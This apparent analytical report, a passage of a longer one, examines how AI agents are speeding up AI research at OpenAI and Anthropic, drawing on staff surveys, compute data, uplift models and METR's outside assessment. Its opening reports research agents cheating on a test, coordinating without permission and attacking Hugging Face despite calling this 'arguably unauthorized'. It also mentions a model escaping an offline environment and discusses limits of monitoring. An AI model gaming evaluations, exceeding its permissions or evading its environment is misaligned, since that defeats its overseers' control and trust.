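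OpenAI traced the behaviour to several causes. One was that cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then reinforced it. Agents also communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. One agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but kept working towards a solution.

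The agents also rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the hidden answer through simpler cheating. They continued because they had concluded from public material about the test that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't.

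Coding agents in everyday use have stronger safeguards, and their users don't normally ask them to attack software. But an agent faces a similar situation, on a small scale, when an engineer asks for a repair that turns out to be impossible. If training rewarded only success, it gave the agent little incentive to report that it is stuck.

### Pauses and restrictions at OpenAI

OpenAI slowed or stopped parts of its research several times over the following months.

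| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down the service that ran code for training, then restored it with restrictions | Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams changed how they worked |
| 7 August | Required higher-security environments for Astra | Computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Its largest planned run was still on hold |
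| 20 September | Paused training of its most advanced models | Training resumed on 1 October |
| 18 November | Said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet safety standards | Slower releases |

The August restrictions on Astra stemmed from OpenAI's preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's own rules require the strictest security at that level, so the restrictions would have applied even if no agent had misbehaved.

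Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes the escape that preceded the September pause, in which another model, still in training, left a supposedly offline environment and reached an outside chatbot. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI gives the dates of the pause and says it has set aside substantial computing power to search continuously for weaknesses in its own defences.

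OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a saved copy of the web. It considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. If that is right, removing live access should hinder research little in the long run, except for evaluations that need live websites.

The two pauses add up to about 25 days, but neither stopped all research. In August, some workloads had resumed under new controls, while a significant number had yet to move to more secure environments. OpenAI said meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the requirements also slow model releases.

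Some of the losses to research continue after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a lab's total computing power is fixed, it has to cut its agents' work by about 17% to monitor all of them. False alarms can also delay work, because staff must pause an activity if they can't rule out a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.

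Anthropic also had to divert effort to a security drive, which it described as "superseding other work (including research) where necessary", according to Gizmodo. One reason it gave was that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling access and monitoring activity.

### Where the computing power went

A restriction on one model displaced research at OpenAI in August. The company's records show that in the week after 7 August, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the loss.

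These percentages are enough to work out the change in the total. If A is the computing power for Astra before the restrictions and B is the amount for other models, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B is about 2.9 times A, and Astra had about a quarter of the total. Out of every 100 chips, Astra therefore went from about 25 to ten, and the other models from about 75 to 87. The total fell by only about 2%.

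The chips stayed busy, but the work they did may have been less useful. If an hour of computing on another model is worth half as much to the lab as an hour on Astra, the total value of the computing falls by about 14%. If researchers had good experiments waiting for the other models, the loss could be close to 2%. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher that month, but that figure doesn't show how much each experiment was worth.

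The 59.2% fall was also measured from an unusual baseline. Work on Astra had already dropped after 20 July, and most of the remaining work before 7 August was testing safety and security improvements. The total reduction since early July was therefore larger, but much of the work that stopped in August wasn't ordinary research. The data cover a single week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, so they can't show how restrictions lasting months would affect research.

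The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the figures also show how much a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. Restricting one model made it harder for the model to do damage, but hardly reduced the computing power available for developing others. Slowing AI research as a whole would require limiting what labs can do with the chips freed by the restriction.

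Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence there is in monitoring. Labs have relied heavily on monitoring models by reading the reasoning they write down as they work, and Pachocki says this is becoming less dependable. If labs respond by restricting more of their models, shifting chips to unrestricted ones will recover less of the lost research, because fewer useful models will be left to work on.

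## What lab staff say

Labs have to ask their staff whether anyone would have done the work without an agent, and whether the people using it are losing skills, because logs only record what the agent did. Staff know the work well, but they may misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

### Forecasts from 2024

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, conducted for Epoch AI. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They doubted AI would be reliable enough, reason deeply enough or have enough new ideas for those other tasks.

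The eight participants disagreed about the pace of automation. Two expected that within five years agents would turn a researcher's plain-English description into working code and experiments, which might automate half or more of their own work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four expected agents to be helpful assistants but to fully automate little of their work.

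They predicted the order roughly correctly but mostly underestimated the pace. Two years later, agents were already writing code and running experiments from plain-language requests, though they often failed. Anthropic's staff reported an average gain of 50%, the top of the optimistic range, after only one year.

Owen's participants also thought that monitoring training runs would be fairly easy to automate, and OpenAI's agents now do better at monitoring than at any other kind of work in its breakdown. The main surprise is analysis, which the participants considered one of the hardest parts to automate. OpenAI's agents complete analysis tasks unaided more often than several kinds of coding. However, OpenAI and the participants may mean different things by analysis. The participants had in mind deciding whether results refute a hypothesis, which is much harder than plotting them.

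### Anthropic's 2025 study

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. It published the results in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%, though they may not have remembered their past productivity accurately.

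In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, respondents chose from ranges such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". The highest option was anything above 100%, which 14% of respondents chose. The average therefore depends on what number Anthropic used for that option. Treating those answers as 200% instead of 110% would raise the average by almost 13 percentage points. Six of the eight options described a gain and only one described a loss, which may have led people to think they should report a gain.

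More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" 0% to 20% of their work to Claude, the lowest option, which includes anyone who could delegate nothing. Anthropic notes that people may have understood the phrase differently. Someone who took it to mean work that needs no checking would give a lower answer than someone who allowed for a quick look at the result.

About half of the sample responded to posts in Slack channels. The rest were recruited through direct messages to 207 people on 20 teams, 31% of whom took part. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to respond. The first question asked for the respondent's name, which probably made it harder for staff to tell their employer that its main product doesn't help. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and recommends anonymous surveys in future.

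Unlike the staff's own accounts, the transcripts don't depend on memory or goodwill. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of tool calls without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. This supports the staff's claim that they were delegating more, but it doesn't show how much time they saved.

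In the interviews, people said they delegated work that was easy to check, low-stakes or boring. One engineer wouldn't use Claude for a task that took less than ten minutes. Another said that explaining everything they knew about their team's code could take longer than doing the work themselves. Most kept design decisions for themselves, but they expected that to change as models improved. In the transcripts, the share of tasks involving code design or planning had already risen from 1% to 10%.

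OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki described a similar division of work in a March 2026 interview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that Pachocki used to type all code by hand, without even autocomplete. AI could now do a week's worth of experiment coding over a weekend, but Pachocki wouldn't let it design a whole complex system.

### Skills and working relations

Many engineers in Anthropic's study said that Claude let them do work outside their own field. One, a back-end engineer, built a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers. Another said that a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising could now become a working session of a couple of hours, with colleagues there to comment.

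Some staff worried that they were getting less practice. When engineers debug a hard problem by hand, they read a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant and learn how the system works along the way. Claude can take them straight to the fault, so they learn less. One senior engineer could usually tell what a good answer should look like, but had learned this over years of working without AI, and thought a junior engineer would have to make a deliberate effort to develop the same ability.

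Engineers who rely on Claude may lose the coding skills they need to supervise it, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". The debugging results in Shen and Tamkin's trial suggest that the concern is reasonable. Some engineers occasionally solve a problem by hand to keep their skills. Others weren't worried, either because they thought the skills would come back if needed or because they didn't expect to need them again.

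The study recorded opinions about skills but didn't test the skills themselves. A lab could plant faults in a sample of code every year and see how many its engineers find without AI. If the number fell, the lab would know that human review was becoming less reliable, even if nobody had noticed the decline.

Engineers also disagreed about whether the work was still enjoyable. One had programmed for 25 years and got much of their professional satisfaction from being good at it. Another had expected to be bored or scared but found that they liked the result rather than the typing. On average, respondents said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves.

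Claude has also replaced some conversations between colleagues. One employee estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions went to Claude. About half of those interviewed said collaboration within their team hadn't changed, but some worked more with Claude than with any person. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked for help less often, but conceded that they got better answers and learned faster.

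An employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called the way colleagues used to help each other a "gift economy". Helping somebody to get a script running took time, but it created a small debt and made the two people more aware of each other's work. Asking Claude is faster and creates no debt. Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer questions in its internal support channel, which suggests that the same thing is happening there. A lab may lose useful information as a result. If five new researchers ask a senior engineer about the same confusing program, the engineer may fix it, but if they all ask Claude, each gets an answer and the program may stay confusing.

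### From 1.5x to 4x

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. It asked how much output they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no access to AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

A smaller survey on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 16 participants. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700% more output, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%, according to a comment on the forum version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If only one person answered 700%, the mean of the other 15 answers was about 115%.

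| Survey | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Amount done in the same time, because of Claude | Mean 1.5x |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 participants | Productivity with the model | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| March 2026 | 130 people from research teams | Output with Mythos Preview and with no AI | Median 4x |

The staff used better models in each successive survey, so some of the rise is probably real. But the surveys asked different people different questions, and the first had a top option of "more than 100%", while later respondents could name any figure. Self-reports have continued to climb since then, to around 12x in informal Slack polls and interviews about Anthropic's most capable internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

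Anthropic believes the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4x. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about their biases or about exactly what the question meant, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

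### What counts as output

Even an honest researcher with a perfect memory could have trouble answering the March question. Suppose that without AI, a researcher runs four ten-hour experiments in a 40-hour week. With an agent, each experiment takes five hours. The researcher now runs six in 30 hours and spends the other ten building five dashboards for viewing the results. Each dashboard would have taken 20 hours by hand, so without AI the researcher would never have built any.

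This week supports at least four estimates of uplift:

- 4x, because doing everything by hand would have taken 160 hours.
- 2x, because each experiment takes half as long.
- 1.5x, because the researcher runs six experiments instead of four.
- About 1.6x, if the five dashboards together are worth half an experiment.

The poll's wording limits the question to projects that people would have worked on regardless, which is meant to exclude the 4x answer. But the dashboards belong to a project that the researcher would have worked on anyway, so some respondents would count them. The wording also doesn't distinguish between the 2x and 1.5x answers, which differ because the researcher now spends less time on experiments.

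Staff in the 2025 study estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was work that nobody would have done without it. Anthropic's examples include dashboards, documentation, and exploratory work that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. In the transcripts, 8.6% of tasks were small repairs and conveniences that people usually put off.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the gain in ordinary work. Suppose a person produces 100 units of work without AI and 150 with it. If 59% of the 150 units involve Claude and 27% of those are new work, about 24 units wouldn't otherwise have existed. The other 126 are the kind of work the person did before, so ordinary work rises by about 26%, roughly half the reported 50% gain. The estimate treats the percentages as shares of output, although respondents may have been thinking of shares of their time.

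Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* argues that "productivity uplift" can mean several things with very different implications. It distinguishes three kinds of speedup:

- Current work acceleration is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. In the example above, it is 4x.
- Serial labour acceleration is how much faster everyone would have to work, in meetings and in thought as well as in coding, for the company to do equally well without AI.
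- Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the company would have to be to do equally well without AI.

A 4x parallel speedup is worth much less than a 4x serial one, because four people can't share one train of thought and have to spend time coordinating.

Redwood Research put Anthropic's serial labour acceleration at about 1.55x, with low confidence, and suspected that well-informed employees would give a similar figure. Its disagreement with the staff survey behind the 4x figure in Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card could therefore be mostly about definitions. Redwood criticised Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the survey, including what it asked and how long people spent answering. It would prefer estimates from a few people who fully understand the definitions to estimates from a representative sample who don't, and would ideally have an outside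 organisation collect them.

### METR's review

Anthropic has also used staff surveys as evidence about risk. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. In May, METR published a review of that argument, which drew on some non-public material, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it.

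METR thought the survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were badly framed. METR's own research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

If this was the same 16-person survey, one answer is 6% of the sample. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and all had said that the model couldn't replace a researcher, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of the staff believing that it could.

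METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. A survey only about replacement would miss such a speedup, because every researcher could truthfully say that Claude can't do their job even if they were getting three times as much done with it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It recommended larger surveys with different framing and finer answer options, along with other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which accounted for changes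 METR expected Anthropic to make, repeated the criticism of the survey. Neither review covers Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published the month before the review, had also used a small survey. One of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. Such discussions can clear up misunderstandings, but they can also bias the result downward if the company only questions people whose answers seem too high.

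### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

In 2026, OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. OpenAI reports that the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

The second answer can be converted into an uplift. If a team of ten would give up four people to keep its agents, then six people with agents are worth at least as much to it as ten without. Each person with agents therefore does the work of about 1.7 people:

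uplift = 1 / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 1.7

The question is close to Redwood Research's parallel labour acceleration, because it compares agents with extra colleagues. The answer is well below 4x, even though OpenAI's researchers had newer models than the Anthropic staff polled in March. But the choice was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away teammates they like. If respondents assumed that they could fall back on older agents, the answer measures only the advantage of the newest ones. Three months is also too short for a team to reorganise, so people who have built their routines around agents might give up a lot to avoid the disruption.

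Another OpenAI poll suggests a larger benefit. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. If the engineer would have doubled a researcher's output, the newest model must more than double it compared with the 2024 model. But an engineer may add less than that, because the researcher has to explain the work and wait for results. The sample is small, but an almost unanimous answer is hard to attribute to chance.

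### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also interviewed researchers about the central ideas behind two of its recent models. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, although models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training (the work on a model after pre-training) and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

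These answers fit the 2024 prediction by Epoch AI's interviewees that AI would automate implementation before ideas. They also suggest that the boundary has begun to shift in pre-training. The evidence for this shift is a few researchers' accounts of two models released about two months apart, so it could partly reflect which projects they were working on.

Anthropic had used interviews in the same way for Mythos Preview. When the model was further above the company's previous trend than expected, Anthropic asked the people responsible for the advances, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not given them significant help. Anthropic says the details that would substantiate this are too sensitive to publish, but that it gave more of them to outside reviewers.

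It is hard to credit an idea to one side when it comes out of a conversation. A researcher might ask why a method fails on long documents, Codex might list six possible causes, and the researcher might pick the fourth and turn it into an experiment. The researcher could reasonably claim the idea for asking the question and recognising the useful answer, but another researcher could just as reasonably credit Codex. Asking only about central ideas also leaves out the many small suggestions that can determine whether a central idea works.

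Researchers at OpenAI still think they are better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention. One pre-training researcher quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* agreed but was not at all sure this would last. OpenAI could track the change more closely by checking saved Codex sessions for who first proposed each idea, instead of relying on what researchers remember after a model's release. The sessions would miss ideas that people had in a meeting or on a walk, so OpenAI would probably give Codex too much credit.

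## From faster tasks to faster AI progress

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, the median researcher reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Published estimates imply that a true fourfold increase in output would make AI progress between 1.3 and 1.8 times as fast. The speedup is smaller because parts of the work still take as long as they used to, and some depend more on chips than on people.

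### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the overall speedup, p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become.

Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, half of them coding, and an agent makes the coding four times as fast. The coding then takes five hours instead of 20, and the project takes 25 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.6x. Even if the coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so faster coding alone can't speed up the project by more than 2x.

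Further gains in coding then add little. Speeding up coding by 40x instead of 4x would save another four and a half hours and raise the overall speedup from 1.6x to 1.95x. Doubling the speed of the other work, which now takes up 80% of the 25 hours, would help more. It would cut the project to 15 hours and raise the overall speedup to about 2.7x.

The value of p has to cover the whole job, including meetings and waiting. People who have just started using a new model may think mostly of the tasks it speeds up, and so overestimate p. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks helps correct this by showing which parts of the job a rising benchmark score doesn't affect.

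### Where the bottleneck moves

Anthropic says it has already run into Amdahl's law, with human code review becoming a bottleneck as agents wrote more code. Its staff have also come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so automating more of the review would still leave the problem of choosing what to work on. That takes research taste, where Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage.

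Anthropic doubts that a shortage of research taste would slow progress much. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing directions took only 5% of researchers' time before AI, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of up to 20x. But that work may take longer with AI, because a researcher with ten times as many results will probably need more time to decide which ones to trust.

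Computing power can also become the bottleneck. Suppose a researcher prepares an experiment for two days and then waits three days for it to run. Preparing it four times as fast cuts the total from five days to three and a half, a speedup of about 1.4x. The researcher could start other experiments while waiting, but only if the lab has spare chips. Otherwise, faster preparation makes the queue longer.

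### When people change what they do

When a task becomes faster, people do more of it, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that they do the same work as before. In 2025, Anthropic's staff reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task but producing considerably more.

Anthropic's code output shows the same thing. If coding took half of engineers' time and every project needed a fixed mix of coding and other work, even instant coding would let them finish only twice as many projects, with twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code. They must be writing more code per project, or doing the other work much faster too.

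METR's Thomas Kwa used the eightfold rise to estimate uplift. In his simplest model, a researcher's output is the square root of the product of code and other work, so extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. With other work unchanged, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The result barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work.

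The estimate changes more if the new code takes more lines to do the same work. METR's 2025 trial suggests, very roughly, that developers used 1.83 times as many lines of code with AI. If that also holds at Anthropic, the uplift is about 1.8x to 2.1x in a version of the calculation where AI speeds up low-stakes code the most. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

For work that nobody would have done by hand, the time saved gives only an upper limit on uplift. If a researcher spends an hour with an agent on work that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the uplift for that hour is at most 25x. It is presumably at least 1x, because otherwise the researcher would have spent the hour on something else.

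METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents estimated productivity gains of 1.4x to 2x.

Working faster also differs from having more workers. Suppose answering a question takes eight experiments, each requiring a day of a researcher's work and the result of the one before. A researcher who works four times as fast can finish in two days if the chips run the experiments fast enough. Four researchers at normal speed would still need about eight days, although they could answer four such questions in that time. Agents provide some of both, because they write code faster than people and a researcher can run many at once.

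Even Redwood Research's "serial labour acceleration", which compares agents with faster staff, only roughly matches what agents do. A reader of Redwood's blog pointed out that writing code by hand would still be time-consuming for faster staff, so they would write less code than staff with agents and do more of other things.

### A model with labour and compute

The simplest way to get from researchers' output to the lab's progress is to treat progress as labour to the power a, multiplied by some function of computing power. If computing power stays fixed and uplift makes labour u times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of

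u^a

If a were 1, a 4x uplift would make progress four times as fast. If a were 0.5, progress would only double.

Estimates differ on how much uplift would double the pace of AI progress. Doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats two years of progress in one year, if caused by AI, as a sign of "dramatic acceleration".

Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would double at an uplift of about 5x, and thinks that the model of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, implies about 8x. In April 2026, Anthropic said doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40x because its survey had found about 4x. None of the three published the exponents below, which come from setting u^a equal to 2, where u is the uplift at which progress doubles. This gives a = ln 2 / ln u.

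| Estimate | Uplift needed to double progress | a | Progress at 1.6x uplift | Progress at 4x uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5x | 0.43 | 1.22x | 1.8x |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research reads its model | about 8x | 0.33 | 1.17x | 1.6x |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40x | 0.19 | 1.09x | 1.3x |

The 1.6x column roughly matches Redwood Research's own estimate of the true uplift from Mythos Preview. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AI Futures Project has a similar estimate. At 1.6x, the three estimates differ by only 13 percentage points. The choice of exponent matters much more if the staff's 4x was right.

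### Why the estimates differ

Redwood Research explains how it got its number. It treats research progress as labour to the power 0.55 times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45, so a 4x uplift makes research about 2.15 times as fast. It attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. The total is therefore

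2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

and reaching 2 takes an uplift of about 5.3x.

The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research also considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour, which would put the required uplift at 3.7x and 21x. The AI Futures Project's 8x falls within that range, but Anthropic's 40x doesn't. The required uplift also depends on how progress is defined. Kwa uses the same 0.55 but looks only at research and development, which would double at about 3.5x.

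Anthropic hasn't published its calculation. It says the conversion rate is low because researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale and because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. Redwood Research leaves out diminishing returns because its formula describes how much faster progress would be at the moment the uplift arrives. The two may therefore disagree partly because they are considering different periods.

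Part of the gap may also come from the survey. If the true uplift was Redwood Research's 1.55x instead of the staff's 4x, ten times the observed uplift is about 16x and a is 0.25, which only partly closes the gap.

OpenAI's survey offers a rough check, because the median researcher would give up either 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep coding agents. If those losses are equally painful, and research output is labour to the power r times computing power to the power 1 − r, then

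0.6^r = 0.7^(1 − r)

and r is about 0.41. In Redwood Research's formula, doubling progress would then take an uplift of about 9x. This is weak evidence, because the answers concern the number of people rather than their speed. Still, it is closer to the two lower estimates than to Anthropic's.

### The case that compute will hold progress back

A fixed exponent may be too optimistic for large uplifts. With fixed computing power, researchers who keep getting faster will eventually have little to do but wait for experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a standard formula that gives labour L and compute C equal weight, research effort is

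R = (½L^k + ½C^k)^(1/k), where k = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute, like a second driver with only one car. If σ is 0.5 and compute doesn't change, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that research never hits a ceiling. The table shows how much research effort rises with fixed compute:

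| σ | Labour 4x | Labour 40x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.6x | 1.95x |
| 1 | 2x | 6.3x |
| 2.58 | 2.3x | about 15x |

Unless σ is close to zero, its value makes only a moderate difference at 4x but a very large one at 40x. A lab could therefore see good gains from its agents now and still be approaching a limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give a σ of 2.58, which would mean labour and compute replace each other easily.

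But the labs' largest models also grew, so experiments close to full size needed more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If this version is right, researchers need a certain number of large experiments no matter how clever they are.

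Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is correct, and their data are limited. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to work other than final training runs. The two figures may use different definitions, and an error in the assumed ratio wouldn't change σ if it stayed constant. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates of σ could be badly off.

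The rest of the case doesn't depend on σ. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best ideas help mainly in large models, small-scale tests will miss some of them. Some improvements also have limits. A kernel that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many agents work on it.

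### The case that it won't

Faster researchers can get more from the same chips by designing experiments more carefully, dropping weak ideas before testing them, and learning more from small runs. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a lab with enough research compute for one full-sized experiment could run 1,000 if it learned to extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size. If AI made researchers better at such extrapolation, the shortage of large experiments would ease. The finding about scale may also have arisen partly because labs with growing computing power had little reason to look for ideas that work best in small models.

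OpenAI's choices suggest that the labour of coding agents is still worth the compute it uses. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It could have used that compute for experiments, so it evidently thought the agents were a better use. The share may have started tiny, though, in which case the lab gave up few experiments.

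The share of work that only people can do may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, with more capable AI taking over a growing share of them. In terms of Amdahl's law, p rises along with s, and raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling from 2x to 10x. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that tasks resistant to automation needn't prevent accelerating progress if automation advances quickly enough. These arguments address concerns about taste and review better than concerns about chips, because the first paper leaves compute bottlenecks out of its model and the second calls the evidence on them mixed.

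A σ of zero is hard to reconcile with the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR attributes most of it to AI and, as The Indian Express reports, is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would be major obstacles over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi.

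The reply is therefore fairly strong for the next year or so, when labs will still be adding chips quickly, but much weaker if AI labour grows a hundredfold while the supply of chips barely changes.

### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask a harder question, which is whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more people or chips. In their model, this depends on the product of three numbers:

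- **The return to research.** The efficiency of training algorithms and the effort that goes into improving them have both roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much one more point on the index raises research effort, and it is the least certain of the three.

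Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, so each extra point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If uplift rose from nothing to 4x over those 16 points, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

Cunningham and colleagues think that 4x is very likely an overestimate. The calculation also assumes that research effort consists only of labour. The gain per point falls to about 5% with Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably added more than the earliest. A lab can also accelerate without reaching 15%, as long as it keeps getting more chips.

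Labs could directly measure how much extra labour speeds up progress by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Redwood Research's estimate implies that doubling labour makes progress 35% faster, and Anthropic's implies 14%. The managers' answers would probably somewhat understate the effect of making researchers faster, because doubling the number of researchers helps less than doubling their speed.

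## An outside assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Estimates of uplift are based on how much faster people work, and converting them into a rate of AI progress requires uncertain assumptions. Researchers can also measure how fast a lab's models are improving, compare that with an earlier period, and look for the cause of any difference. Acceleration is the current rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate, so at 2x a lab makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

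METR took this approach at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. It thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration.

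### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

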